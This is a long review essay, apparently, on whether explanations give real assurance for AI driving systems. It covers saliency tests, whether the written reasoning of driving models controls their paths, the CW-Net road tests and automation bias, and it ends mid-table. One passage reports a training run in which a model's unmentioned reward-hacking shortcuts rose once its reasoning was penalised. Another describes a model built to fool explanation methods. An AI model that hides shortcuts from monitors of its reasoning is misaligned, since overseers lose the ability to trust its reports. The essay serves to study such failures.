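A safety case can be wrong even if every report in it is accurate. Its claims may leave out a hazard, the test images may not represent the streets, or the reasoning may be faulty. This kind of doubt, called assurance uncertainty, concerns the argument for the car's safety rather than the car's behaviour directly. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses its causes to explain why assurance is weaker for AI-based systems than for conventional ones. The paper proposes several extensions to conventional methods and cautiously suggests that combining them in one framework could narrow the gap.

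In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) based the safety case on a causal model and asked which causal relationships each piece of evidence evaluates. An assessor can ask the same about an explanation. For example, heat maps may reduce doubt about whether a detector misses pedestrians because it has learned to recognise crossings instead of people. They don't reduce doubt about whether engineers have fully described the ODD.

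Explanations also add new doubts. Jia and colleagues had to include separate claims that their methods for ranking features and generating counterfactuals were reasonable choices, and they concede that researchers have no agreed way to compare such methods. A heat map reduces overall uncertainty only if it removes more doubt about the detector than the heat-map method itself introduces.

### Convincing and valid

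According to an international standard quoted by Stroud (2026), an assurance argument should be "convincing and valid". Critics can object that explanations may make an argument more convincing without making it more valid. For example, an assessor who sees a neat outline around every pedestrian may become more confident in a detector that is no safer than before.

A calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident (odds of 9:1) that a detector has no serious flaw. Heat maps look sensible for 95% of sound detectors, but also for 90% of flawed ones, because most flaws appear only in rare scenes. Sensible maps should therefore multiply the odds by 95/90, which raises confidence to 90.5%. Strange-looking maps should halve the original odds, which lowers confidence to 82%. If the assessor wrongly believes that only 20% of flawed detectors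 produce sensible maps, seeing sensible maps raises their confidence from 90% to 97.7%.

Ward and Habli anticipated part of this problem. They warn that many evaluation methods measure how well explanations convince users, so their pattern also requires evidence of faithfulness. That would exclude invented explanations, but a faithful heat map of an ordinary street provides little evidence about the rare scene in which the detector fails. Ward and Habli also cite research in which explanations that closely matched a model's outputs still misled people, partly because quite different explanations can match the same outputs equally well.

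Gigiu proposes treating explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and requiring tests of performance, bias and safety alongside them. This is sensible, but the same paper calls explanations core safety evidence rather than supplementary material, and assessors would need to know how much weight to give them. Neither Gigiu, Ward and Habli nor Jia and colleagues tested their proposals on assessors, so this work doesn't show how often assessors give explanations too much weight.

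In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) argue that a safety claim can count as knowledge, not just belief, if a well-structured argument supports it with defeasible evidence, meaning evidence that later findings could overturn. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to prove anything by itself to count as evidence, but there must be a real chance that it will count against the system.

Developers can provide that chance by writing down beforehand which heat maps would count against the detector. They can also train some versions with deliberate flaws, such as a reliance on zebra crossings, and measure how many of those flaws a reviewer finds from the heat maps without knowing which versions are flawed. The assessor would then have a measured figure for flaws of that kind instead of the 20% assumed in the example.

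## Do explanations report what the system actually did?

A reviewer who searches heat maps for planted flaws needs the maps to be faithful, meaning they show what actually caused the system's output. An explanation can be unfaithful even if everything in it is true. Suppose a car brakes and its screen shows "pedestrian ahead". A pedestrian is on the crossing, but the car may have braked because the brake lights of the van in front came on. The passenger would see the pedestrian and have no reason to doubt the message.

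### Testing a stated reason

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the input it cites and checking whether the action changes. If it cites a pedestrian, they erase the pedestrian from the recorded camera images, leave everything else unchanged and run the software again.

| Change to the images | Car braked for the pedestrian | Car braked for the van's lights | Car would brake for either |
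|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the pedestrian | Keeps its speed | Still brakes | Still brakes |
| Erase the brake lights | Still brakes | Keeps its speed | Still brakes |
| Erase both | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |

The last column shows why one edit may not be enough. If either sight alone would have made the car brake, the car still brakes after the pedestrian is erased. An engineer who stopped testing there would wrongly conclude that the car had not responded to the pedestrian.

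Some driving models write a sentence before they plan, which allows a different test. Engineers can keep the images the same, replace "pedestrian ahead" with "road clear" in the text, and see whether the plan changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, sets the standard that removing a critical object from the written reasoning should change the planned path in a predictable way.

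The two tests can give different results. If the car still brakes after the sentence changes, the sentence didn't control the braking, but it may have reported the cause correctly. For safety, engineers should usually want the car to brake anyway, because a car that detects a pedestrian shouldn't drive on just because a sentence is wrong. But then readers can't assume that the car will act on the sentence, and correcting it won't change how the car drives.

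### How each kind of explanation can mislead

**Heat maps and feature attributions.** Many heat maps are made by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and others by covering parts of the image in turn. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it relied on should have changed completely. Some methods passed this test, but with some popular ones, such as guided backpropagation, the map hardly changed and still traced the object's outline, much as a simple edge detector would.

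A harder test followed in 2019, when Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. With many methods, accuracy fell no further than when they deleted pixels at random. In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld found that the result of the randomisation test depends partly on the task used to train the network, so the result is not decisive. In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a common family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about how a model would respond to a changed input. The family includes SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others.

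Averages over many decisions can also hide exceptions, as they could in the ventilator study. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses an earlier experiment that used SHAP on a car trained to follow another car. Forward speeds and the gap between the cars mattered most, while two other readings, apparently the cars' sideways speeds, had little effect. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that engineers could remove those two readings. But sideways speed would matter in the rare moment when the car in front swerves.

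A simple stand-in model, or surrogate, for the driving software might be the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within 30 metres". If pedestrians and brake lights nearly always appear together in the test drives, this rule will match the car's behaviour almost perfectly even if the car responds only to the lights. A developer could also exploit the method to hide what a system does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to judge real people's risk of reoffending but used harmless features to judge the artificial records that explanation methods generate. The explanations then pointed to the harmless features.

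**Counterfactuals**, which describe what the system would have done in an altered case, come closest to the intervention test. One might state that the car would have driven on without the pedestrian. If engineers ran the real driving system on the edited images, the statement is true of those images, but it may be incomplete. If a car brakes only when it sees both a pedestrian and brake lights, removing either would make it drive on, so an explanation that mentions only the pedestrian omits half of the rule. The edit may also be flawed, leaving an erased car's shadow or the red glow of its tail lights on the road.

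A language model can generate an explanation of a car's actions from a recording, without access to the driving software. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested how easily a questioner can mislead such a model. They gave Video-LLaVA, which answers questions about videos, six driving clips of 4 to 12 seconds. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three of them. In a fourth clip the car turned right, but they asked why it was turning left, and the model answered that the car was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic. Another misleading question led it to report a red light where there was no traffic light. In the last clip the car drove through a red light, and the model answered that the light was turning green.

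Six hand-picked clips can show that such failures happen, but not how often. The ordinary questions were all about real drives and the difficult ones about simulated drives, so the simulation may have contributed to the errors. The more basic problem is that Video-LLaVA had not driven any of the cars, so even its correct answers were guesses from watching the video about why the car acted. A question that contains a false assumption can reveal this when the model gives an equally fluent reason for something that never happened.

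**Models that decide through named concepts.** A concept-based model first scores concepts such as "pedestrian on crossing" and "vehicle ahead braking", then decides from the scores alone, so the link between concept scores and decision is faithful by design. An engineer can overwrite a score and see the decision change. The link between the image and the concepts is less certain. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information beyond the named concept. For instance, a pedestrian score of 0.83 instead of 0.81 might also encode whether the brake lights are on, because training rewards any detail that improves the final decision. Engineers who build planners around concepts, as in CW-Net, therefore have to check that each score measures the concept it is named after.

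### Driving models that write out their reasoning

The newest driving models seem to avoid the bystander problem because one network both explains and drives. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and usually a route instruction. It generates reasoning, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", and then a path, a list of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds.

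In most of these models, the part that produces the path can use the written reasoning, but it can also use the images and the car's recent motion directly, so the path need not depend on the reasoning. In OneVL, the written reasoning has no connection to the path, because a separate branch of the network generates it.

Developers try to use training data to connect a system's explanations to its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes labels that pair each piece of reasoning with one driving decision and include only causes that were visible before the decision. This discourages the model from citing things it could not have seen. But the labels teach the model to write good reasons for what a recorded driver did, and the model's own path may have other causes.

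### Taking the reasoning away

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 scenes, leaving out different information each time. Planning scores fell sharply without the text that gave the car's speed, past positions and route, but barely changed without the reasoning. A model trained with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as one trained with everything. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

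This experiment shows that models can learn to plan well without reasoning. It doesn't show that a model trained to reason ignores what it writes, because each version was a different model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) separates two properties that reasoning can have one without the other: it is functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action.

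In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning from models that had already learned to use it, either by hiding the text from the part that produces the path or by stopping the model from generating it. They tested the models on scenes from a set of 1,000 unusual situations, such as road closures and accidents, and scored each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Without reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5's score rose from 4.69 to 4.81, Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10 and AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.30. OneVL's score fell from 3.91 to 3.85 when they removed hidden reasoning steps instead of text. Most of these changes are about the size of the variation between runs.

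### Changing what the reasoning says

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether the content of a model's reasoning affects its plan, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had four models write their reasoning for a scene, edited the text, and had each model plan again from the edited text and the same images. Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Others reversed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or pasted in a decision from another scene.

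Any change of wording may disturb a model slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each piece of reasoning and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the new and original paths. For scale, the researchers also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras. All figures are in metres.

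| Model and test set | Delete text | Filler | Reverse the decision | Paste in another decision | Blank the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM (799 scenes) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV (349 scenes) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
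| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION depended mainly on whether some normal-looking text was present. Deleting the text moved their paths more than reversing its meaning did, and reversing the decision in ORION's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing did. Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path without any text, but changing the text's meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more, so its reasoning has some influence. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but has had extra reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, so training may strengthen the connection between reasoning and path.

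Even so, the influence is modest. The largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras, though that comparison is harsh because a car without cameras cannot see the road at all. For another comparison, a car that begins to brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, will be on average 1.5 metres behind its original plan over the next three seconds. Reversing a decision to stop or go should therefore move the path by well over 0.64 metres, although reversing a nudge within a lane might not.

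The results for Alpamayo-1.5 also show why deletion alone is a poor test of faithfulness. Wagner and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues both found that removing the model's reasoning made little difference. This is more likely because the model relies on the images when it has no text than because it always ignores the text. It probably gives some weight to text that clearly describes a different manoeuvre. The two experiments seem to disagree about deletion for AutoVLA because they measured different things. Removing the text can move a path by half a metre without making it worse.

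Other evidence suggests that the reasoning has a weaker influence on the path. Wagner and colleagues made the two Alpamayo models' reasoning more and more random until it was nonsense, and the quality of the models' paths fell only moderately. In Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), *CausalDriveBench*, swapping in contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged in a single scene, but the average over 349 scenes is better evidence. Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) across 13 models between path error and accuracy on questions about cause and effect in traffic. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and answering such questions well isn't the same as reporting the reasons for one's own path, but the result is a reason not to treat good answers as evidence of good driving.

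### Erasing the object itself

For three of the models, Manalu and colleagues also found 425 cases in which the model's reasoning gave a single removable object as the cause of the manoeuvre. They erased the object from every camera view, along with its shadows and reflections, and reran the model.

The new reasoning consistently omitted the erased object. This is encouraging because it means the models were describing what was in the images, not just repeating likely hazards. The paths were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The experiment shows that this mismatch can happen, but Manalu and colleagues don't report how often it did.

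### Do the words match the path?

A simpler check, which needs no editing, compares the direction stated in a model's output with the direction of its path. Manalu and colleagues found that the two matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) for AutoVLA. For Alpamayo-1.5, they matched in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%), no better than a coin toss. Some of those mismatches may come from the measurement, which classified each path by the side on which it ended. A car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left, so its path would be counted as going left.

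AutoVLA's words usually matched its path, but changing the words had little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path responded more to such changes, but often in the opposite direction. Words and path can match because both depend on the same images and route instruction, so a match doesn't show that the words caused the path or that the stated reason was the real one. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the words misdescribed what the car was about to do.

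Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and acceleration described in each model's reasoning with the path it planned, and found mismatches in all ten models they tested. They counted a scene as fully coherent only if every action matched, and between 3% and 50% of scenes met that standard, depending on the model. The standard is strict, since one mismatch among four actions is enough to fail, and between 50% and 77% of individual actions matched. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenes.

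When a model's written actions and its planned path disagreed, the written actions usually described the better manoeuvre. Wagner and colleagues turned the written actions into paths using a simple model of vehicle motion, and this improved planning for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose original paths were better than those built from their written actions. Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for auditing a model than people assume. It may well be useful for finding out what a model could do, but a better plan that the car didn't follow doesn't explain to an investigator why the car did what it did. The tests also didn't simulate how other road users would react, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real traffic.

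Another advantage of turning words into motion is that the words then control the car, but this also means that a wrong sentence becomes a wrong manoeuvre. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) investigates a less drastic option, which is to check for mismatches between the reasoning and the planned path while the car is driving. This is difficult because the reasoning refers to the scene ("yield to the cyclist") while the path is only a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to locate the cyclist before it can tell whether the car is yielding. When a remote assistant has to approve a manoeuvre, drawing the planned path on the screen would be safer than relying on the model's description of it.

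### Training models to be more faithful

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness directly. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision. They trained a second model to judge whether these steps fit the images, each other and the path, and rewarded the driving model for steps that did. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 4% larger.

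Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model both mentioned the hazard and reacted to it appropriately in 7.6% of them, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report could easily be chance. The difference was larger for the paths alone, with the new model's responding appropriately in 32% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 15%.

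They also accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, since a model could choose its path by some other process and still produce an explanation that matches. Google's Gemini both labelled the judge's training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's own criteria for consistency.

Rewards and penalties can also change what a model's reasoning reveals without improving its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but the share of such shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. That model was not driving a car,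 but a driving model rewarded for plausible reasons could similarly learn to leave out implausible ones. Developers who train for consistency therefore need to keep some intervention tests out of training, so that the model cannot learn to pass them.

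## What happened when a self-driving car explained itself to its safety driver?

A driving model can write sentences that have little to do with the path it plans. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tried to rule this out by rebuilding the last part of a planner so that it could choose a path using only a short list of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". They then put the planner in a real car and showed the concepts to the safety driver. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network). *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026.

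Earlier researchers had mostly tested explanations of driving in surveys and simulators, or with a person driving in place of the machine. In Motional's car, the explanations came from the car's own planner as it ran, and the safety driver could act on them.

### Forcing the choice through named concepts

The original planner doesn't work from camera images. Perception software gives it a description of the scene, including other road users, the map and the route, and it then takes four steps:

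1. A generator proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
2. One encoder condenses the scene into a set of numbers, h.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each candidate path τᵢ to give a new set of numbers, zᵢ.
4. A reward layer, R, turns zᵢ into a single score, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do.

The car follows the path with the highest score. Motional trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour.

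Nobody can read the numbers in zᵢ. CW-Net therefore replaces the reward layer with two new layers. A concept classifier, C, converts zᵢ into a score for each named concept, and a new reward layer, R′, scores the path from those concept scores alone:

original planner: choose the τᵢ with the largest R(E(h, τᵢ))

CW-Net: choose the τᵢ with the largest R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

CW-Net rates how strongly each candidate path matches each concept, combines the ratings into one score per path, and picks the path with the best score. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the classifier on scenes with labels such as "close to cyclist", and trained the new reward layer to pick the same paths as the original planner. For the published version, they used 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

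As in other concept-based models, the decision depends on the concept scores alone, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. This guarantee covers only the last step, from concept scores to decision. CW-Net's explanations can show that the planner stopped because the scene resembled others with a stopped vehicle ahead, but not why the scene was judged similar. An earlier method from some of the same researchers, which compared each scene with specific examples, gave more indication of why. The concepts also don't explain where the candidate paths came from. If the generator proposes only bad paths, the reward layer can only pick the least bad one. The preprint mentions a fourth road event, which the researchers left out of their main results, where a concept was active but the generator was at fault.

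The display also shows the driver only the winning path's concept scores, as percentages, although the planner chooses by comparing all the paths. Suppose the car stops and the screen shows 70% for "approaching stopped vehicle". If the path that kept going also scored 70%, this concept can't have affected the choice between them. The driver would need to see the losing path's score as well to know whether it did.

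### Good driving from poor labels

The researchers compared the planner with and without CW-Net in nuPlan, a large simulated driving benchmark, and found a difference of less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the best entries to the nuPlan challenge, though a little weak at setting off from a standstill. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who co-wrote the study, says Motional had chosen an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps". Tomov also reports a difference in driving of under 1% for the published version.

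The concept classifier did much worse than the driving. In the preprint, its accuracy averaged 54%. It found 77% of the scenes to which a concept applied (its recall), but when it reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time (its precision). Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 10% for "close to another vehicle" and zero for "close to cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the validation results published with the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

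Surprisingly, the planner can decide from these scores alone and still drive as well as before, probably because the scores contain more information than their names suggest. The training labels describe a type of scene, which is the same whichever path the car takes. A classifier that recognised only scenes would give every candidate path identical scores, and the reward layer could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also vary with the path. Some of that variation fits the names, since one path may pass closer to a cyclist than another. The rest may be whatever information lets the reward layer copy the original planner, so the label "approaching stopped vehicle" might partly mean "the original planner would have stopped here". That would be the same kind of leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found in other concept-based models.

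### Parked cars and a traffic cone

The researchers ran the road tests on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver drove manually between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each test, and took over if the car did something unsafe. A support engineer and a researcher rode along. The dashboard showed a map with the objects the car had detected, its planned path in green, and the concept percentages.

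In one place the car kept stopping just short of a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high reading for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The reading fell and the car drove off.

This was a reasonable test, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else around it. A bigger problem is that the researchers used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the concepts run alongside the original planner and don't influence the path. The faithfulness guarantee therefore didn't apply to the label. The label pointed to the right cause, but the evidence for that came from moving the car.

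Elsewhere the car regularly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and repeated the run, the car stopped in the same place, with almost the same speeds and concept readings. On a measure of the difference between two runs, the concept readings scored 1.12 and the speeds 1.6, while unrelated events averaged more than 200.

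Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong about it. This gives less direct support to the display's explanation, because the experiment manipulated the road and not the stopped-vehicle score. With CW-Net, engineers could run a more direct test by holding that score at zero and seeing whether the car drives on. They would still have to find out what at that spot raised the score. Even so, the display gave them a better place to start than the cone, and Tomov writes that it helped the researchers resolve the problem.

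### The cyclist the planner ignored

The cyclist tests are the most important of the three because the car made no visible mistakes. The driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, which set the speed at which the car had to respond. The car stopped safely every time, and the driver concluded that it was responding to the cyclist.

But the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Over several runs, the driver noticed this and became more careful. The driver took a running start from far back at first, but later began from a standstill closer to the cyclist, so that the car was moving more slowly.

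Kenny and colleagues then analysed the recordings. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had ignored this one. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate rule-based system overruled it.

A log of these tests would have shown a series of safe stops. An assessor could easily have counted them as evidence for two layers of protection, the planner and the backup, when only the backup was working. If the planner never yields to cyclists, the car is only as safe around them as its backup, but an assessor couldn't tell this from a few dozen safe stops.

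The driver was therefore right to be cautious, but it is less clear that the display gave good grounds for caution. The cyclist label had zero precision in validation, meaning it was wrong every time it came on, so a reading near zero was unsurprising. The reading might have been near zero even if the planner had been avoiding cyclists by using some other concept. It showed that the cyclist concept contributed almost nothing to the choice of path, but only the later analysis established that the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

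The preprint gives more than one diagnosis. Its account of the road test attributes the problem to the planner's missing inputs, while its conclusion suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that part of the training method didn't work. These faults need different repairs, because more scenes with cyclists won't help a planner that has no usable information about where the cyclist is.

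MIT News credits the explanations with revealing that the planner wasn't set up to detect the cyclist and had chosen a dangerous path. The Rundown follows the preprint's order of events more closely, reporting that the low reading made the driver cautious and that investigators found the cause afterwards. An engineer with time to investigate can make good use of a clue like this, but a driver who has to decide within a second or two has only the clue to go on.

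In the cyclist tests, the backup system braked the car without any concept triggering it, so Tomov's statement that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it" does not hold for the whole car. CW-Net explains only the planner, and the backup produced no concepts. A message such as "backup braking: planned path blocked" would have shown the driver which part of the car had acted. The dashboard may already have contained another warning, since it displayed both the detected objects and the planned path, and a green line running through a cyclist is hard to misread. A trial comparing CW-Net with a screen that displays only those two items would show how much the concepts add.

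### Labels that are wrong about the road

In each of the three events, the label either described the street accurately or influenced the planner, but not both.

| Event | Reading | True of the road? | Did the concept influence the planner? | What stopped the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | "Close to another vehicle", high | Yes | No, in the version used | The planner, probably because of the parked cars |
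| Traffic cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle", high | No | Yes | The planner |
| Cyclist | "Close to cyclist", under 1% | No | Hardly at all | The rule-based backup |

The cone incident is the strongest argument for CW-Net. The false label was useful because it exposed the planner's mistake: a safety driver can see that no vehicle has stopped ahead, and so learns from the label that the car is about to brake unnecessarily. A more accurate classifier would have been less informative here if it had left that mistake hidden. In STAMP terms, the label is feedback about the planner's process model, and it corrects the driver's understanding of the car rather than of the road.

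This works only if the person knows which of the two the label describes. Someone beside the driver can compare the screen with the street, so the label would be good feedback for them. A remote assistant sees the street only through cameras, perhaps in poor light, and may read "approaching stopped vehicle" as a fact about the road. With 20% precision, that reading would be wrong four times out of five, which would make the label dangerous.

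Low precision makes the display less useful even to the driver. On the test drives, the car tended to slow down when the stopped-vehicle reading was above 50%, so in those tests the reading was a useful sign of braking. But many of the false labels in the simulator must have had little effect on the car's path, because its driving could hardly have stayed within 1% of the original planner's if every false label had made it brake. A driver who sees a concept light up therefore can't tell from the percentage alone whether the label is correct or whether the car will act on it.

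Failing to detect a concept is worse than detecting one falsely. A false "approaching stopped vehicle" at least prompts the driver to look up and check, whereas a concept that fails to light up gives the driver nothing to check unless they already know it should be lit. In the cyclist tests, the driver was approaching a cyclist on purpose and had the cyclist reading available. On an ordinary street, a driver would have to notice that one of several percentages was too low. The list of concepts is also limited, so if the planner goes wrong over something that isn't on it, such as a horse or a fallen cable, there is no reading for the driver to check.

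Causal faithfulness is therefore enough to show what caused the planner to choose this path over the others. Engineers looking for faults need that information, and they can check a false lead by rerunning the test. A person who has to judge whether the next hundred metres are safe also needs reliable labels, and the preprint's labels were unreliable.

### The online studies

Results from one driver can't show whether explanations help people in general, so for the preprint, Kenny and colleagues took 120 people through simulated versions of the three road events from the driver's position. One group saw the CW-Net explanation, while the other saw a generic explanation so that both had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

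Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 without it. The difference, about 1.6 standard deviations, is very large for an experiment of this type. Ratings varied nearly twice as much in the CW-Net group, so the explanation seems to have persuaded some people much more than others.

The ratings measure whether people gave up a particular wrong belief. In each event the explanation contradicted that belief, so a participant who believed whatever the screen showed would have done well. A false explanation that attributed the car's behavior to a pothole might have been just as effective at changing people's minds about the cone. Giving a third group false explanations would have shown whether people were evaluating the explanations or just accepting them. The researchers also chose these events because the explanations had been helpful in them on the road, so the results don't show how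 people do when the display is misleading.

For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested whether people could predict what the car would do, which is closer to a safety driver's job. According to The Rundown, one study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situational awareness had 99 people, not counting those who failed attention checks. The online work was larger than the road tests, as MIT News says, but both studies were smaller than the preprint's. In the 99-person study, the researchers compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a harder comparison than generic text because speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do next. People predicted better with the concepts, including in surprising events, but neither MIT News nor The Rundown reports by how much.

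The 99-person study used recordings made on public roads around Las Vegas while a person drove the car, so the concepts the planner reported didn't cause the car's movements. If participants were predicting those movements, "approaching stopped vehicle" could have helped them because human drivers also brake for stopped vehicles. The result would then support the concepts as a useful summary of a street scene, but it would be weaker evidence that people can use them to foresee a machine's mistakes. The best evidence for that is still the track tests, which covered one car and a few situations.

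### From a private lot to traffic

No one has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes, as The Rundown points out. The cyclist tests did change what the driver did, a result most studies of explanation lack. But the change came between runs, after the driver had watched the same reading several times. The tests did not show a driver spotting a bad reading and taking over in time to avoid a collision. That would be the real test of an explanation meant for safety drivers, and it is hard to stage safely.

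The tests also covered only one type of planner. Kenny and colleagues write that their method can be added to any trained network without retraining it from scratch, but it fits most naturally where a final layer scores a set of candidate paths. Many newer vision-language-action models generate a path directly, so engineers would have to decide where in the network to put the concepts and then show again that the driving had not become worse.

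The road tests also did not follow a driver over months of use. A safety driver who sees dozens of false labels a day could learn which ones matter and calibrate their trust better, or could stop looking at the screen and miss the display when it is right.

According to The Rundown's summary of the researchers' project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display would have to avoid distracting them. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in the two seconds it might take to read a few percentages. A driver on a private lot, with an engineer and a researcher also in the car, has time to look at a screen, but a driver in traffic would be looking away from the road just when the car was doing something unexpected.

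## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

The safety driver in the CW-Net tests had several runs on a private lot to work out what a strange reading meant, but most supervisors have to judge a machine's decision once, quickly, and often while doing something else. In driving simulators, medical studies and online experiments, explanations often make people trust a system more, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch its mistakes.

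### What oversight requires of a person

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand and monitor a system, and to correct or stop it in time. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to know what would help, decide to step in, and act before it is too late. They also need the authority and the controls to act.

An error gets through if the supervisor fails at any of these five points. If they succeed at each one 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, they will stop only 59% of errors. If explanations ensured that the supervisor always understood the problem, this would rise to 66%. Explanations can help people notice, understand and decide, but they can't give a driver more time or give a remote assistant a way to move a stranded car.

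### Why people miss the errors of a reliable machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand also lose the skill they will need when the automation fails.

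Watching is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. A safety driver in a good self-driving car may have to watch for a whole shift.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or follow its bad advice despite evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term more broadly, for the tendency to either ignore automation or trust it completely.

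This bias is hard to remove because it usually leads to the right decision with less effort. Suppose that one in 1,000 plans that robotaxis send to their remote assistants is dangerous, and that an assistant answers 100 requests per shift. The assistant will see a dangerous plan about once every ten shifts. An assistant who approved every request without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. Attaching a reason to each request gives the assistant something to check, but it may also make the request more convincing.

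### Four outcomes that studies often merge

When researchers report that explanations "work", they may mean any of four things.

| Outcome | Typical measure | How it can improve without making anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of satisfaction or annoyance | People may prefer a message that leaves out what they need |
| Trust | Ratings of willingness to rely on the system | Trust may rise even while the system is failing |
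| Prediction | Questions about the situation or the system's next action | People may foresee a mistake too late to prevent it |
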